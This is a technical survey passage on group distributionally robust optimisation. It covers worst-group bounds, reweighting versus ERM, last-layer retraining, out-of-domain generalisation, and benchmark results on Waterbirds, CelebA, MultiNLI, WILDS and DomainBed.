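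Let V be the lowest worst-domain risk of any single model, and assume that losses lie between 0 and 1. The model that achieves V has a loss of at most V on every mixture, so the oracle's loss in each round is at most αV. The adversary's average regret is at most √(2(ln m)/T). Adding the two gives

highest average risk on any domain ≤ αV + √(2(ln m)/T)

The argument doesn't use convexity in w. In the two-domain example, the oracle returns w = 0 and w = 1 about equally often under Hedge. Choosing between them at random gives an expected risk of about 0.5 on each domain, lower than the 0.75 of the best single model. But any single draw has a risk of 1 on one domain, as with the random classifiers described earlier.

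Chen and colleagues prove that finding a good single model is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect oracle. They avoid this problem by averaging the predictions of several models, which works if the loss is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or cross-entropy. For example, if two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label, their cross-entropy losses average 1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

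The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With eight domains, the bound requires 416 trained networks to bring the regret term down to 0.1, and the averaged predictor has to run all of them. Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with several kinds of image corruption, and it did better than training for average performance or for each corruption separately. They acknowledge that they have no proof that neural-network training meets the oracle assumption. It is especially hard to come within a constant factor of the lowest loss when that loss is close to zero, but the theorem also holds if the oracle comes within a fixed amount of the lowest loss instead.

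### Learning a single neuron

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee about the parameters themselves for a single neuron. The neuron predicts σ(w·x) from an input x, where σ is a known function such as ReLU, and the loss is squared error. The labels can be wrong in any way, and there can be any number of groups, K.

Even this small problem has bad stationary points. Suppose x is a single positive number, the correct output is x, and σ is ReLU. At w = −1, the neuron outputs 0 for every example and the gradient is zero, although w = 1 fits every example exactly. Cao and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that, for every w, each group has enough examples on which the neuron is clearly active. They also assume that these examples vary in every direction and that very large inputs are exponentially rare.

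Let w* be the robust optimum and OPT its loss on its worst group. With order d/ε² examples from each group, where d is the number of inputs, the algorithm returns a ŵ that with high probability satisfies

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT + ε

for a constant C that doesn't depend on d, K or ε. These orders leave out logarithms and some constants. Without a penalty on the mixture, the algorithm takes about √K/ε iterations. The distance bound also limits the loss on every group. The neuron's error at ŵ is its error at w* plus the change in its prediction, so its squared error is at most twice the sum of their squares. The first part averages at most OPT on each group, and the second is at most of order ‖ŵ − w*‖².

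If one neuron fits every group perfectly, OPT is zero and the algorithm finds that neuron to any desired accuracy. If OPT is large, the bound may be uninformative, because C is unspecified and greater than 1. Fast algorithms can't avoid some factor like this, because even with one group and normally distributed inputs, getting within ε of the lowest loss takes time that grows as d raised to a power of 1/ε.

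The algorithm updates the model using mixture weights extrapolated in the direction of their last change. In the simplest version these are 2q_t − q_{t−1}, so if the weights go from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1), the update uses (1.1, −0.1). This anticipates the adversary's next move, much as the optimistic methods anticipate gradients. Negative weights complicate the proof because they turn a convex loss into a concave one. Cao and colleagues therefore replace the losses with linear lower bounds before extrapolating.

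Earlier work on robustly learning a neuron extrapolated the model's parameters, which requires storing extra copies of them. Extrapolating the mixture requires storing only K more numbers and works with standard optimisers such as Adam, so it could also be tried in language-model pre-training.

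## Does a low worst-domain training loss carry over to fresh data?

A large neural network can reach almost zero loss on every domain's training examples and still do badly on fresh examples from the smallest domain. The convergence bounds don't rule this out because, when training reuses stored examples, they cover only the training loss.

Write R̂_i(w) for the average loss on the stored examples from domain i, and Φ̂(w) for the largest of these averages. As before, Φ(w) is the largest true risk. If training returns ŵ and the robust optimum is w*, then

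Φ(ŵ) − Φ(w*) = [Φ̂(ŵ) − Φ̂(w*)] + [Φ(ŵ) − Φ̂(ŵ)] + [Φ̂(w*) − Φ(w*)]

The first bracket is at most the optimisation error, which longer training can reduce. The second is the generalisation gap of the returned model, which longer training can increase. The third is the sampling error for one fixed model, which is small unless a domain has very few examples.

Small domains rarely have enough data to provide new examples in every round. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues made 300 passes over a dataset whose smallest group had 56 images.

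### When the network fits every example

An overparameterised network has many more parameters than training examples and can often fit all the examples. Every R̂_i is then close to zero, and so is the average under any mixture. Since losses can't be negative, the network is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The adversary's Hedge update multiplies every weight by about exp(0) = 1, so the mixture barely changes, and the model's gradient is close to zero under any mixture.

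Sagawa and colleagues showed the problem in 2019 on three datasets where an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. Each group combines one label with one value of that feature.

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Some later papers list these sizes with the two kinds of bird swapped.)
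- CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, and combines entailment with a negation word.

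They fine-tuned pretrained versions of ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
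| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods had a test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, but about 95% on average. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher than the other method's under the same settings. This gap is consistent with the zero-loss argument, because two networks can both fit every training example and still make different predictions on new ones.

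### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues added a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss and raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit all the training data, so the choice of objective affected which groups they fit well. ERM lost accuracy on the small groups, which barely affect the average loss. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy above 93%, and most of this accuracy carried over to the test data.

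On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy improved only when group DRO was combined with the penalty, reaching 86.7%. Without the penalty, group DRO did no better than ERM, which reached 41.1%. Adding the penalty to ERM lowered its worst-group accuracy to 37.8%. With the penalty, group DRO's average accuracy was about two points lower than ERM's.

Early stopping had a similar effect. Training of the image networks stopped after one pass through the data, before they could memorise the rare examples. Early stopping also helped on MultiNLI, where stronger penalties did not.

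The training groups didn't have to match the evaluation groups exactly. In another CelebA experiment, group DRO trained on 64 groups, formed by replacing the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

The Waterbirds results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose settings using a validation set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as unbalanced as the training set.

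### A bound that depends on the smallest domain

Mohri and colleagues prove a bound on the generalisation gap that shows why small domains are the difficulty. Let n_i be the number of training examples from domain i and n the total, and suppose losses lie between 0 and M. For a fixed mixture q, the argument has three steps:

1. Replacing one example from domain i changes the q-weighted training loss by at most q_i M/n_i.
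2. Squaring these changes and adding them over all the examples gives M² Σ q_i²/n_i. By McDiarmid's inequality, the largest gap for any model in the class then exceeds its expected value by at most M√(½ ln(1/δ) Σ q_i²/n_i), with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
3. The expected value is at most twice the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models' losses can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs.

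To cover every mixture, they apply this to a finite grid of mixtures and allow for the distance to the nearest grid point.

The reciprocal of Σ q_i²/n_i acts as an effective sample size. The table lists it for Waterbirds, along with the fluctuation term from step 2 for M = 1 and δ = 5%.

| Mixture | Effective sample size | Fluctuation term |
|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the training data | 4,795 | 0.018 |
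| Equal weights | 652 | 0.048 |
| Waterbirds on land only | 56 | 0.16 |

Since the adversary may choose the last mixture, the worst-case guarantee depends on the smallest domain, however much data the others have.

The complexity term also grows. For classifiers whose losses have VC dimension d, it is at most √(2d ln(en/d)/n_min), where n_min is the size of the smallest domain and n is at least d. The bound is uninformative for a network that can fit arbitrary labels, because the network's complexity is too high. It is therefore consistent with the CelebA result, but nobody could have used it to predict how well the regularised networks would do.

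### Adjusting for group size

Mohri and colleagues use their bound to justify penalizing the adversary for moving its weights q_i away from the training shares n_i/n. The penalty is proportional to the sum of (q_i − n_i/n)²/(n_i/n), so concentrating weight on a small domain incurs a large penalty. This makes the estimated loss more reliable but reduces protection for small domains.

Sagawa and colleagues adjust in the opposite direction. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. They therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's loss and minimise the largest value of

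R̂_i(w) + C/√n_i

where C is a constant chosen on validation data. This is the calibrated objective from earlier with r_i = −C/√n_i. With C = 2, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the adversary pays more attention to the smaller group.

The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the larger groups did worse. The adjustment can't replace regularisation, because once a network fits every example, the gradient is zero even if the adversary moves all its weight to the smallest group.

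Upweighting is a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO after tuning the penalties and stopping times for both. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than upweighting on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%). The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7%, ERM 66.4% and upweighting 64.8%. Upweighting seemed to overemphasise the rare group there, at the expense of the others.

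Slowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, study how the robust objective relates to the average loss over a suitably weighted dataset. Finding suitable weights generally requires solving the robust problem first, and for non-convex losses such weights may not exist, as the earlier counterexample showed.

### Why reweighting can end at the same model as ERM

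The zero-loss argument does not determine which of the many perfectly fitting models training will find. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some settings the weights on training examples do not affect which one it finds. The results cover any method that gives each example a weight in every round and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, including ERM, upweighting and group DRO.

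A linear model with three parameters w, starting at zero, has one training example from each of two domains. The first has input (1, 0, 1) and label 1, and the second has input (0, 1, 1) and label −1. Under squared error, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so w is always a linear combination of the two inputs. The only such combination that fits both labels is w = (1, −1, 0). The parameters (0, −2, 1) also fit both labels, but gradient descent from zero can't reach them under any domain weights. Changing the domain weights therefore changes the path gradient descent takes, but not the solution it reaches.

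The same argument works for any linear model with linearly independent inputs if the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues checked it with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO converged to the same values for all 784 parameters.

The result also extends to very wide networks, which are almost linear in their parameters during training. If the example weights settle at positive values, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ by at most order D^(−1/4), where D is the width. Adding a small penalty on the parameters changes little. If the regularised network still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε, plus the width term. To make a larger difference, the penalty has to make the training fit noticeably worse, as it did in the experiments on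 Waterbirds and CelebA.

These network results are for squared error. Under the logistic loss, which is standard for classification, the loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. In linear models, the direction of the parameters converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, however the training examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues couldn't extend this result to unregularised networks, because the linear approximation of the network fails as the parameters grow. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds under standard settings therefore doesn't contradict their results.

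*Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion as a claim that reweighting cannot improve on ERM. That claim is too strong in general, because the theorems assume long training and a close fit to the data. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but argue that it has made little difference in realistic applications. They recommend more data, better pretraining, wider margins for small groups, or losses for which the final classifier depends on the weights.

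### Discarding data and retraining one layer

If the final model depends on which examples it must fit, removing examples can change it even when reweighting them can't. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the simplest form of removal, randomly discarding examples until every group was the same size as the smallest, then training with ERM. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

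In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ERM on all the training data, then replace only its last layer. They fit the new layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, using logistic regression on the features the network has already learned.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a set of online comments, grouped by the identities they mention, that a model must classify as toxic or not.

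| Method | Results from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Upweighting | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Balanced subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
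| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Kirichenko and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO averaged 80.5% and balanced subsampling 78.8%. The methods that used group labels in training differed significantly only on MultiNLI. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per pass through its data, compared with 39 for group DRO. It also depended less on regularisation. When the researchers allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, its average fell by 1.5 points, group DRO's by 10.3 and upweighting's by 12.

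MultiNLI is the main evidence for group DRO in this comparison. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Balanced subsampling discards 96% of the pairs to remove a fairly mild correlation. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this does more harm than good, whereas group DRO can change the weights only as much as needed.

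The strength of the ERM baseline matters more than the small differences among the robust methods. On CelebA's worst group, ERM scored 47.8% in the 2019 comparison with upweighting but 79.7% here, where the search also covered learning rates and batch sizes. The stronger baseline removes most of group DRO's 41-point lead from 2019. But the new search may have been less favourable to group DRO, because its listed settings don't include the group-size adjustment.

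All these methods use group labels to choose settings, even the ones that train without those labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. So a small validation set with reliable group labels may help more than group labels for the whole training set.

Last-layer retraining works because ERM often learns the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also cite later work by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that ERM's features were about as useful as group DRO's.

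The comparison between last-layer retraining and group DRO isn't quite like for like, because retraining learns from the validation examples, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. This matters on Waterbirds because the balanced validation set has well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Retraining the last layer on the original training data worked less well.

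Later papers address two other weaknesses. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) deals with the need for group labels by balancing only the classes in the held-out data. Across four datasets, this achieved an average of 94% of the full method's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without any balancing. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can lose useful information before its last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by training the new classifier on selected features from all layers.

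How one balances the data also matters. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) distinguishes between removing examples from large classes and repeating examples from small ones. In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, removing data to balance the classes averaged 69.6%, below ERM's 73.5%, while sampling the classes equally averaged 76.2%. Random removal can eliminate most of a rare group within a class. Discarding data to make the groups themselves equal in size can help in both theory and practice. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves this for widest-margin classifiers on data where extreme values are common, because a large group has more extreme examples, which can push the boundary towards a small one.

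The scores in the table come from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for today's models. Even so, the scores show that an improvement should be credited to the adversary only if group DRO beats a well-tuned ERM model, balanced subsampling and last-layer retraining.

### Confidence intervals for the robust model

Even without overfitting, the robust model varies with the sample of training data. Statisticians usually approximate this variation with a normal distribution, but the approximation can fail when the data also determine the mixture weights.

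The noisy quadratic example shows one reason. The robust choice of w there rises with the variance v of domain B's noise until v reaches 1, and then stays at w = 1. Suppose v is really 1 but has to be estimated. In about half of all datasets the estimate will be too high, which gives w = 1, and in the rest w will be lower. More data brings the lower values closer to 1, but the distribution of w stays one-sided because B's weight can't exceed 1.

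Weights can also be unstable when domains are very similar. Suppose A's risk is w² and B's is (w−0.1)² + v, where v is now B's noise minus A's and its true value is zero. Equal weights are correct, but overestimating v by 0.01 moves all the weight to B, and underestimating it by the same amount moves it all to A.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, found both problems in simulations with two domains of 400 examples each. Their adversary mixes label probabilities given the input, and unlabelled target data determine the input distribution. This is the same as group DRO if every domain and the target have the same input distribution. With d input features and n examples in the smallest domain, the estimated parameters still approach the true ones at a rate of √(d/n), but standard 95% intervals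 can miss the true value much more than 5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which measure variation by refitting the model to resampled data, failed in the same cases.

Their alternative treats uncertainty about the mixture separately:

1. Add random noise to the estimates that determine the mixture, in line with their sampling error, and repeat this 500 times or more. Discard the extreme cases.
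2. Solve for the adversary's mixture in each remaining case.
3. Treat each mixture as fixed, fit the model, and calculate an ordinary normal interval for the parameter of interest.
4. Combine all the intervals into one.

With enough repetitions, at least one of the mixtures is probably very close to the correct one, so its interval has the right coverage. The combined interval is longer, but its length still shrinks as 1/√n. In simulations, the combined interval kept at least the intended coverage, and 500 repetitions took about 20 seconds. The theory covers linear classifiers, not neural networks. It also requires plenty of unlabelled target data and domains that are not too similar.

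The accuracy of a finished network is easier to measure, because fresh test examples from each domain give an ordinary confidence interval for that domain. These intervals are still wide for small domains. For example, the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues report for group DRO on CelebA has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 93%.

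## Does it help on a domain that was not in training?

Group DRO's guarantee covers any test distribution that is a mixture of the training domains. For other distributions, it weakens as the distance to the nearest mixture grows, and for a new domain it is often too loose to be useful. Consistent with this, group DRO often helps in experiments when the test groups appeared in training, but on new domains it has generally done no better than ERM.

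### How far the guarantee stretches

We can adapt an example from Mohri and colleagues about two populations of phone users. Suppose 70% of people with expensive phones are technical users, compared with 5% of people with cheap phones. If the data depend only on the type of user, mixtures of these two domains cover every population with between 5% and 70% technical users. If a model has an error of at most 10% on both domains, the same is true on all of these populations. A population with 90% technical users is not a mixture of the two, so bounding the model's error there needs a separate argument.

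The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let Q be the test distribution and P_q the mixture of training domains with weights q, and suppose losses lie between 0 and M.

1. The expected loss under Q minus the expected loss under P_q is the sum, over all possible examples z, of (Q(z) − P_q(z)) times the loss on z.
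2. Where Q(z) is smaller than P_q(z), the term is at most zero, because losses are not negative. Elsewhere the loss is at most M, and the differences Q(z) − P_q(z) add up to the total variation distance. The whole sum is therefore at most M times that distance.
3. The risk on P_q is at most the largest R_i(w). This holds for every q, so we can choose the mixture nearest to Q.

The result is

risk on Q ≤ max over i of R_i(w) + M × min over q of TV(Q, P_q)

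In the phone example, the nearest mixture to the new population is the expensive-phone domain, at a distance of at most 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The error on the new population is therefore at most 10% + 20% = 30%. This bound is loose, but it rules out a collapse in accuracy.

If a new hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image and no training image has one, the distance is 1 and the bound is 110%, even if the model ignores the corner. The distance can be large even when the difference isn't visible. For images of one scene with 10,000 pixels and independent, normally distributed noise, brightening every pixel by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation gives a distance of 0.99.

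The bound applies to any model, including one trained with ERM. Robust training can lower only the first term. We can't use unlabelled data to confirm that the distance is small, because the labels may have changed as well as the inputs. Other bounds use a distance that counts only the differences a given class of classifiers can detect. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes one such bound, by Albuquerque and colleagues. It grows with both the distance from the test domain to the set of mixtures and the largest discrepancy between training domains.

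### What can change in a new domain

| Change | Example | What group DRO covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of the training domains | More technical users among phone owners | Every mixture |
| Inputs, with the same relation of label to input | A hospital with older patients | New inputs only if they are a mixture of the old ones |
| Relation of label to input | The same symptoms point to a different disease | Only relations that a mixture of the training domains can produce |

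If a new domain differs only in its inputs, a model that already gives the right answer for every input doesn't need robust training. Robust training can help a small model use more of its capacity on rare inputs, but it adds no information about inputs that never appeared in training.

The data within a group can also change while the group keeps its name and share. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of bird species in the smallest Waterbirds group. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. On a similar version of CelebA, one method that had done well on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The paper's method, like Konti and colleagues', lets the adversary change the data within groups too.

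Coloured MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, isolates the third kind of change. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The labels also contain random errors, so a classifier that uses only shape is right at most 75% of the time.

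A classifier that uses only colour has errors of 20% and 10% on the training domains, while one that uses only shape has an error of 25% on both. Of the two, group DRO picks the colour classifier because its worst error is lower. The test domain is at a distance of 0.7 from the nearest mixture of the training domains, so the colour classifier's error there is at most 20% + 70% = 90%, which is also its actual error.

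### Mixtures with negative weights

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let the adversary go beyond the mixtures by using negative weights. The weights still sum to one, but each can be as low as −α. The adversary's best reply is to put −α on every domain except the worst, so the objective becomes

(1 + mα) × (largest R_i(w)) − α × (R_1(w) + … + R_m(w))

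Setting α to zero gives group DRO. A larger α penalises differences between the domains' risks more heavily, on the assumption that these differences may be larger at test time than in training.

On Coloured MNIST, the objective is 0.2 + 0.1α for the colour classifier and 0.25 for the shape classifier, so the shape classifier has the lower objective once α exceeds 0.5. Weights of 8 and −7 on the two training domains reproduce the test domain exactly, giving the colour classifier a risk of 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. But negative weights can also describe impossible distributions. When α exceeds 1, the adversary can choose one in which colour matches the label more than 100% of the time.

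In practice, Krueger and colleagues preferred a simpler objective, the sum of the risks plus β times their variance. It reached 68.7% accuracy on the Coloured MNIST test domain, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. However, they acknowledge that some of these results came from tuning on the test domain.

They also prove that equal risks can identify causes in a linear model. Suppose the domains include three different interventions on every input variable, each fixing that variable at some value. A predictor with the same squared error on all the domains must then use the label's true causes with the correct coefficients. Few real datasets include such a range of interventions.

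Noise is a bigger problem for this method than for group DRO. In the earlier example with a noisy domain, group DRO has risks of 1 and 4. Making the risks equal requires w = 2.5, which raises both to 6.25. Krueger and colleagues found that their method did poorly in simulations where some domains were inherently noisier.

### Why ERM is hard to beat over many rounds

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a single worst case is often the wrong test, because the next domain is rarely chosen to hurt the model. They instead study the learner's regret in a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses parameters, the adversary chooses a mixture of the domains, and the learner can then update.

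For strongly convex risks, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, unless a single choice of parameters is best on every domain, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log t over t rounds, even if it knows all the domains in advance. In the quadratic example, the lower bound is (ln t)/32. ERM on all the mixtures seen so far achieves regret of order log t, so no method can improve on its rate.

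Negative weights make the game much harder, because subtracting one convex risk from another can give a non-convex function. If the adversary can react to the learner, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. If the adversary must fix its choices in advance, a version of ERM with added noise achieves regret of order √T over T rounds, which is the best possible. But it needs a solver for non-convex problems, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that achieving regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard.

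These results apply to a developer who keeps encountering new domains, can retrain after each one, and cares about total loss. They do not show that ERM is as good as group DRO against the worst mixture in a single round, where group DRO is optimal by definition.

### An adversary that builds plausible domains

An adversary can construct new domains from causal assumptions instead of reweighting the training domains. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) illustrate this in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* with panels of people who answer moral questions. The answers depend on each person's moral outlook, which the data do not record. A prediction therefore combines two steps, inferring what kind of person probably answered and predicting what such a person would say. They assume that the second step is the same in every panel, while the first changes.

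The training data determine only the combined prediction, so many different pairs of steps fit equally well. Each pair implies different answers in a new panel. The method uses this freedom as follows:

1. Train a classifier with ERM on top of a neural network's features, which then stay fixed.
2. Let the adversary search for a pair of steps that fits the training data, along with a linear change to the features, so that the resulting new domain gives the classifier a high risk.
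3. Add that domain to a list, and retrain the classifier to minimise its worst risk over the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the worst risk stops changing.

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the classifier provably approaches the lowest possible worst-case risk over all the domains the assumptions allow. One assumption is that the linear changes map the inputs of each domain, including the unseen one, onto those of the others. Nobody can check this for the unseen domain without data from it. If the match is off by a distance of up to ε in the features, the best achievable worst-case risk rises by at most a constant times ε.

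On the Coloured MNIST test domain, where the link between colour and label was reversed, the method reached 76.0% accuracy, about the highest possible using shape alone. ERM and group DRO both reached 10.0%. On PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the method averaged 84.6%, compared with 85.5% for ERM and 84.4% for group DRO. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that drawing style changes the second step too, which would violate their assumption. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects, the method averaged 69.3%, compared with the best earlier score of 68.7%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim took the other methods' scores from an earlier benchmark and used a network pretrained with an additional augmentation technique, which may explain a difference this small.

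### Tests with groups seen in training and tests with new domains

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared group DRO and ERM on ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test data. The test domains are new in five datasets, the test groups all appear in training in one, and the other four combine both settings. Each dataset has its own measure, and higher scores are better on all of them.

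| Dataset | Test domains | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups seen in training | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| iWildCam (animal photos) | New cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | New experimental batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | New molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat photos) | New countries | 51.2 | 47.9 |
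| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | New users, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code completion) | New code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO was ahead only on CivilComments. Part of its 14-point lead there came from a weak baseline, since Idrissi and colleagues later got 61.3% from ERM with more tuning. On Camelyon17 the difference was well within the variation between runs, and on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA group DRO was clearly worse. The new domains could be learned. On RxRx1, for example, an ERM model whose training data included some of the test batches scored 39.8.

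Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had found much the same on seven image datasets. Their benchmark, DomainBed, hides one domain at a time, trains on the others and tests on the hidden one. The researchers tried 20 random settings of every method for each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. ERM averaged 67.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ERM by more than a point. About three quarters of group DRO's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. DomainNet's domains include infographics, which are much harder to classify than photos, so the adversary may have put its weight on images the model could not learn well.

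Newer pretrained models show a similar split. For groups seen in training, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results with CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. With the larger of two CLIP versions, worst-group accuracy on the MetaShift image dataset was 93.9% for group DRO and 84.6% for a linear classifier trained with ERM. However, CLIP also reached 93.9% without further training when the researchers described the groups in its text prompts. On five tabular benchmarks, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) found that group DRO averaged 71.79% on the worst group, close to the 73.66% of the paper's own method. The choice of groups still matters with pretrained models. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) found that very fine groups prevented robust training from working well.

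Recent evidence about group DRO itself on new domains is scarcer. The largest 2026 comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* by Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), leaves it out. They tested ERM and eight specialised methods on data that combine video, sound, text or other signals, and trained 7,402 networks, most of them on top of pretrained ones. They call the improvements over ERM marginal, which seems too harsh. The best method beat ERM by 4 to 6 points on kitchen videos and by 8 points on motor faults, though the motor networks had no pretraining. On sentiment analysis, the best lead was only 1 point. The ranking also changed from task to task, so a developer could not have known which method to pick. One method among the best on kitchen videos came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM.

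A test domain may also not be new to a pretrained model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before fine-tuning on the training domains. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on images with a strong match and could be almost zero on those with a weak one. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the weakly matched images, so their high average scores depend heavily on pretraining. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) adds domain information to the model's input. This usually beat ERM on PACS, but only marginally for the largest models.

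### Choosing a model without target data

The natural way to choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, is to measure accuracy on data like the test data, but no such data are available for a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing the settings. The last column gives the average accuracy on Coloured MNIST alone for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain.

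| Validation data | ERM, all datasets | Group DRO, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
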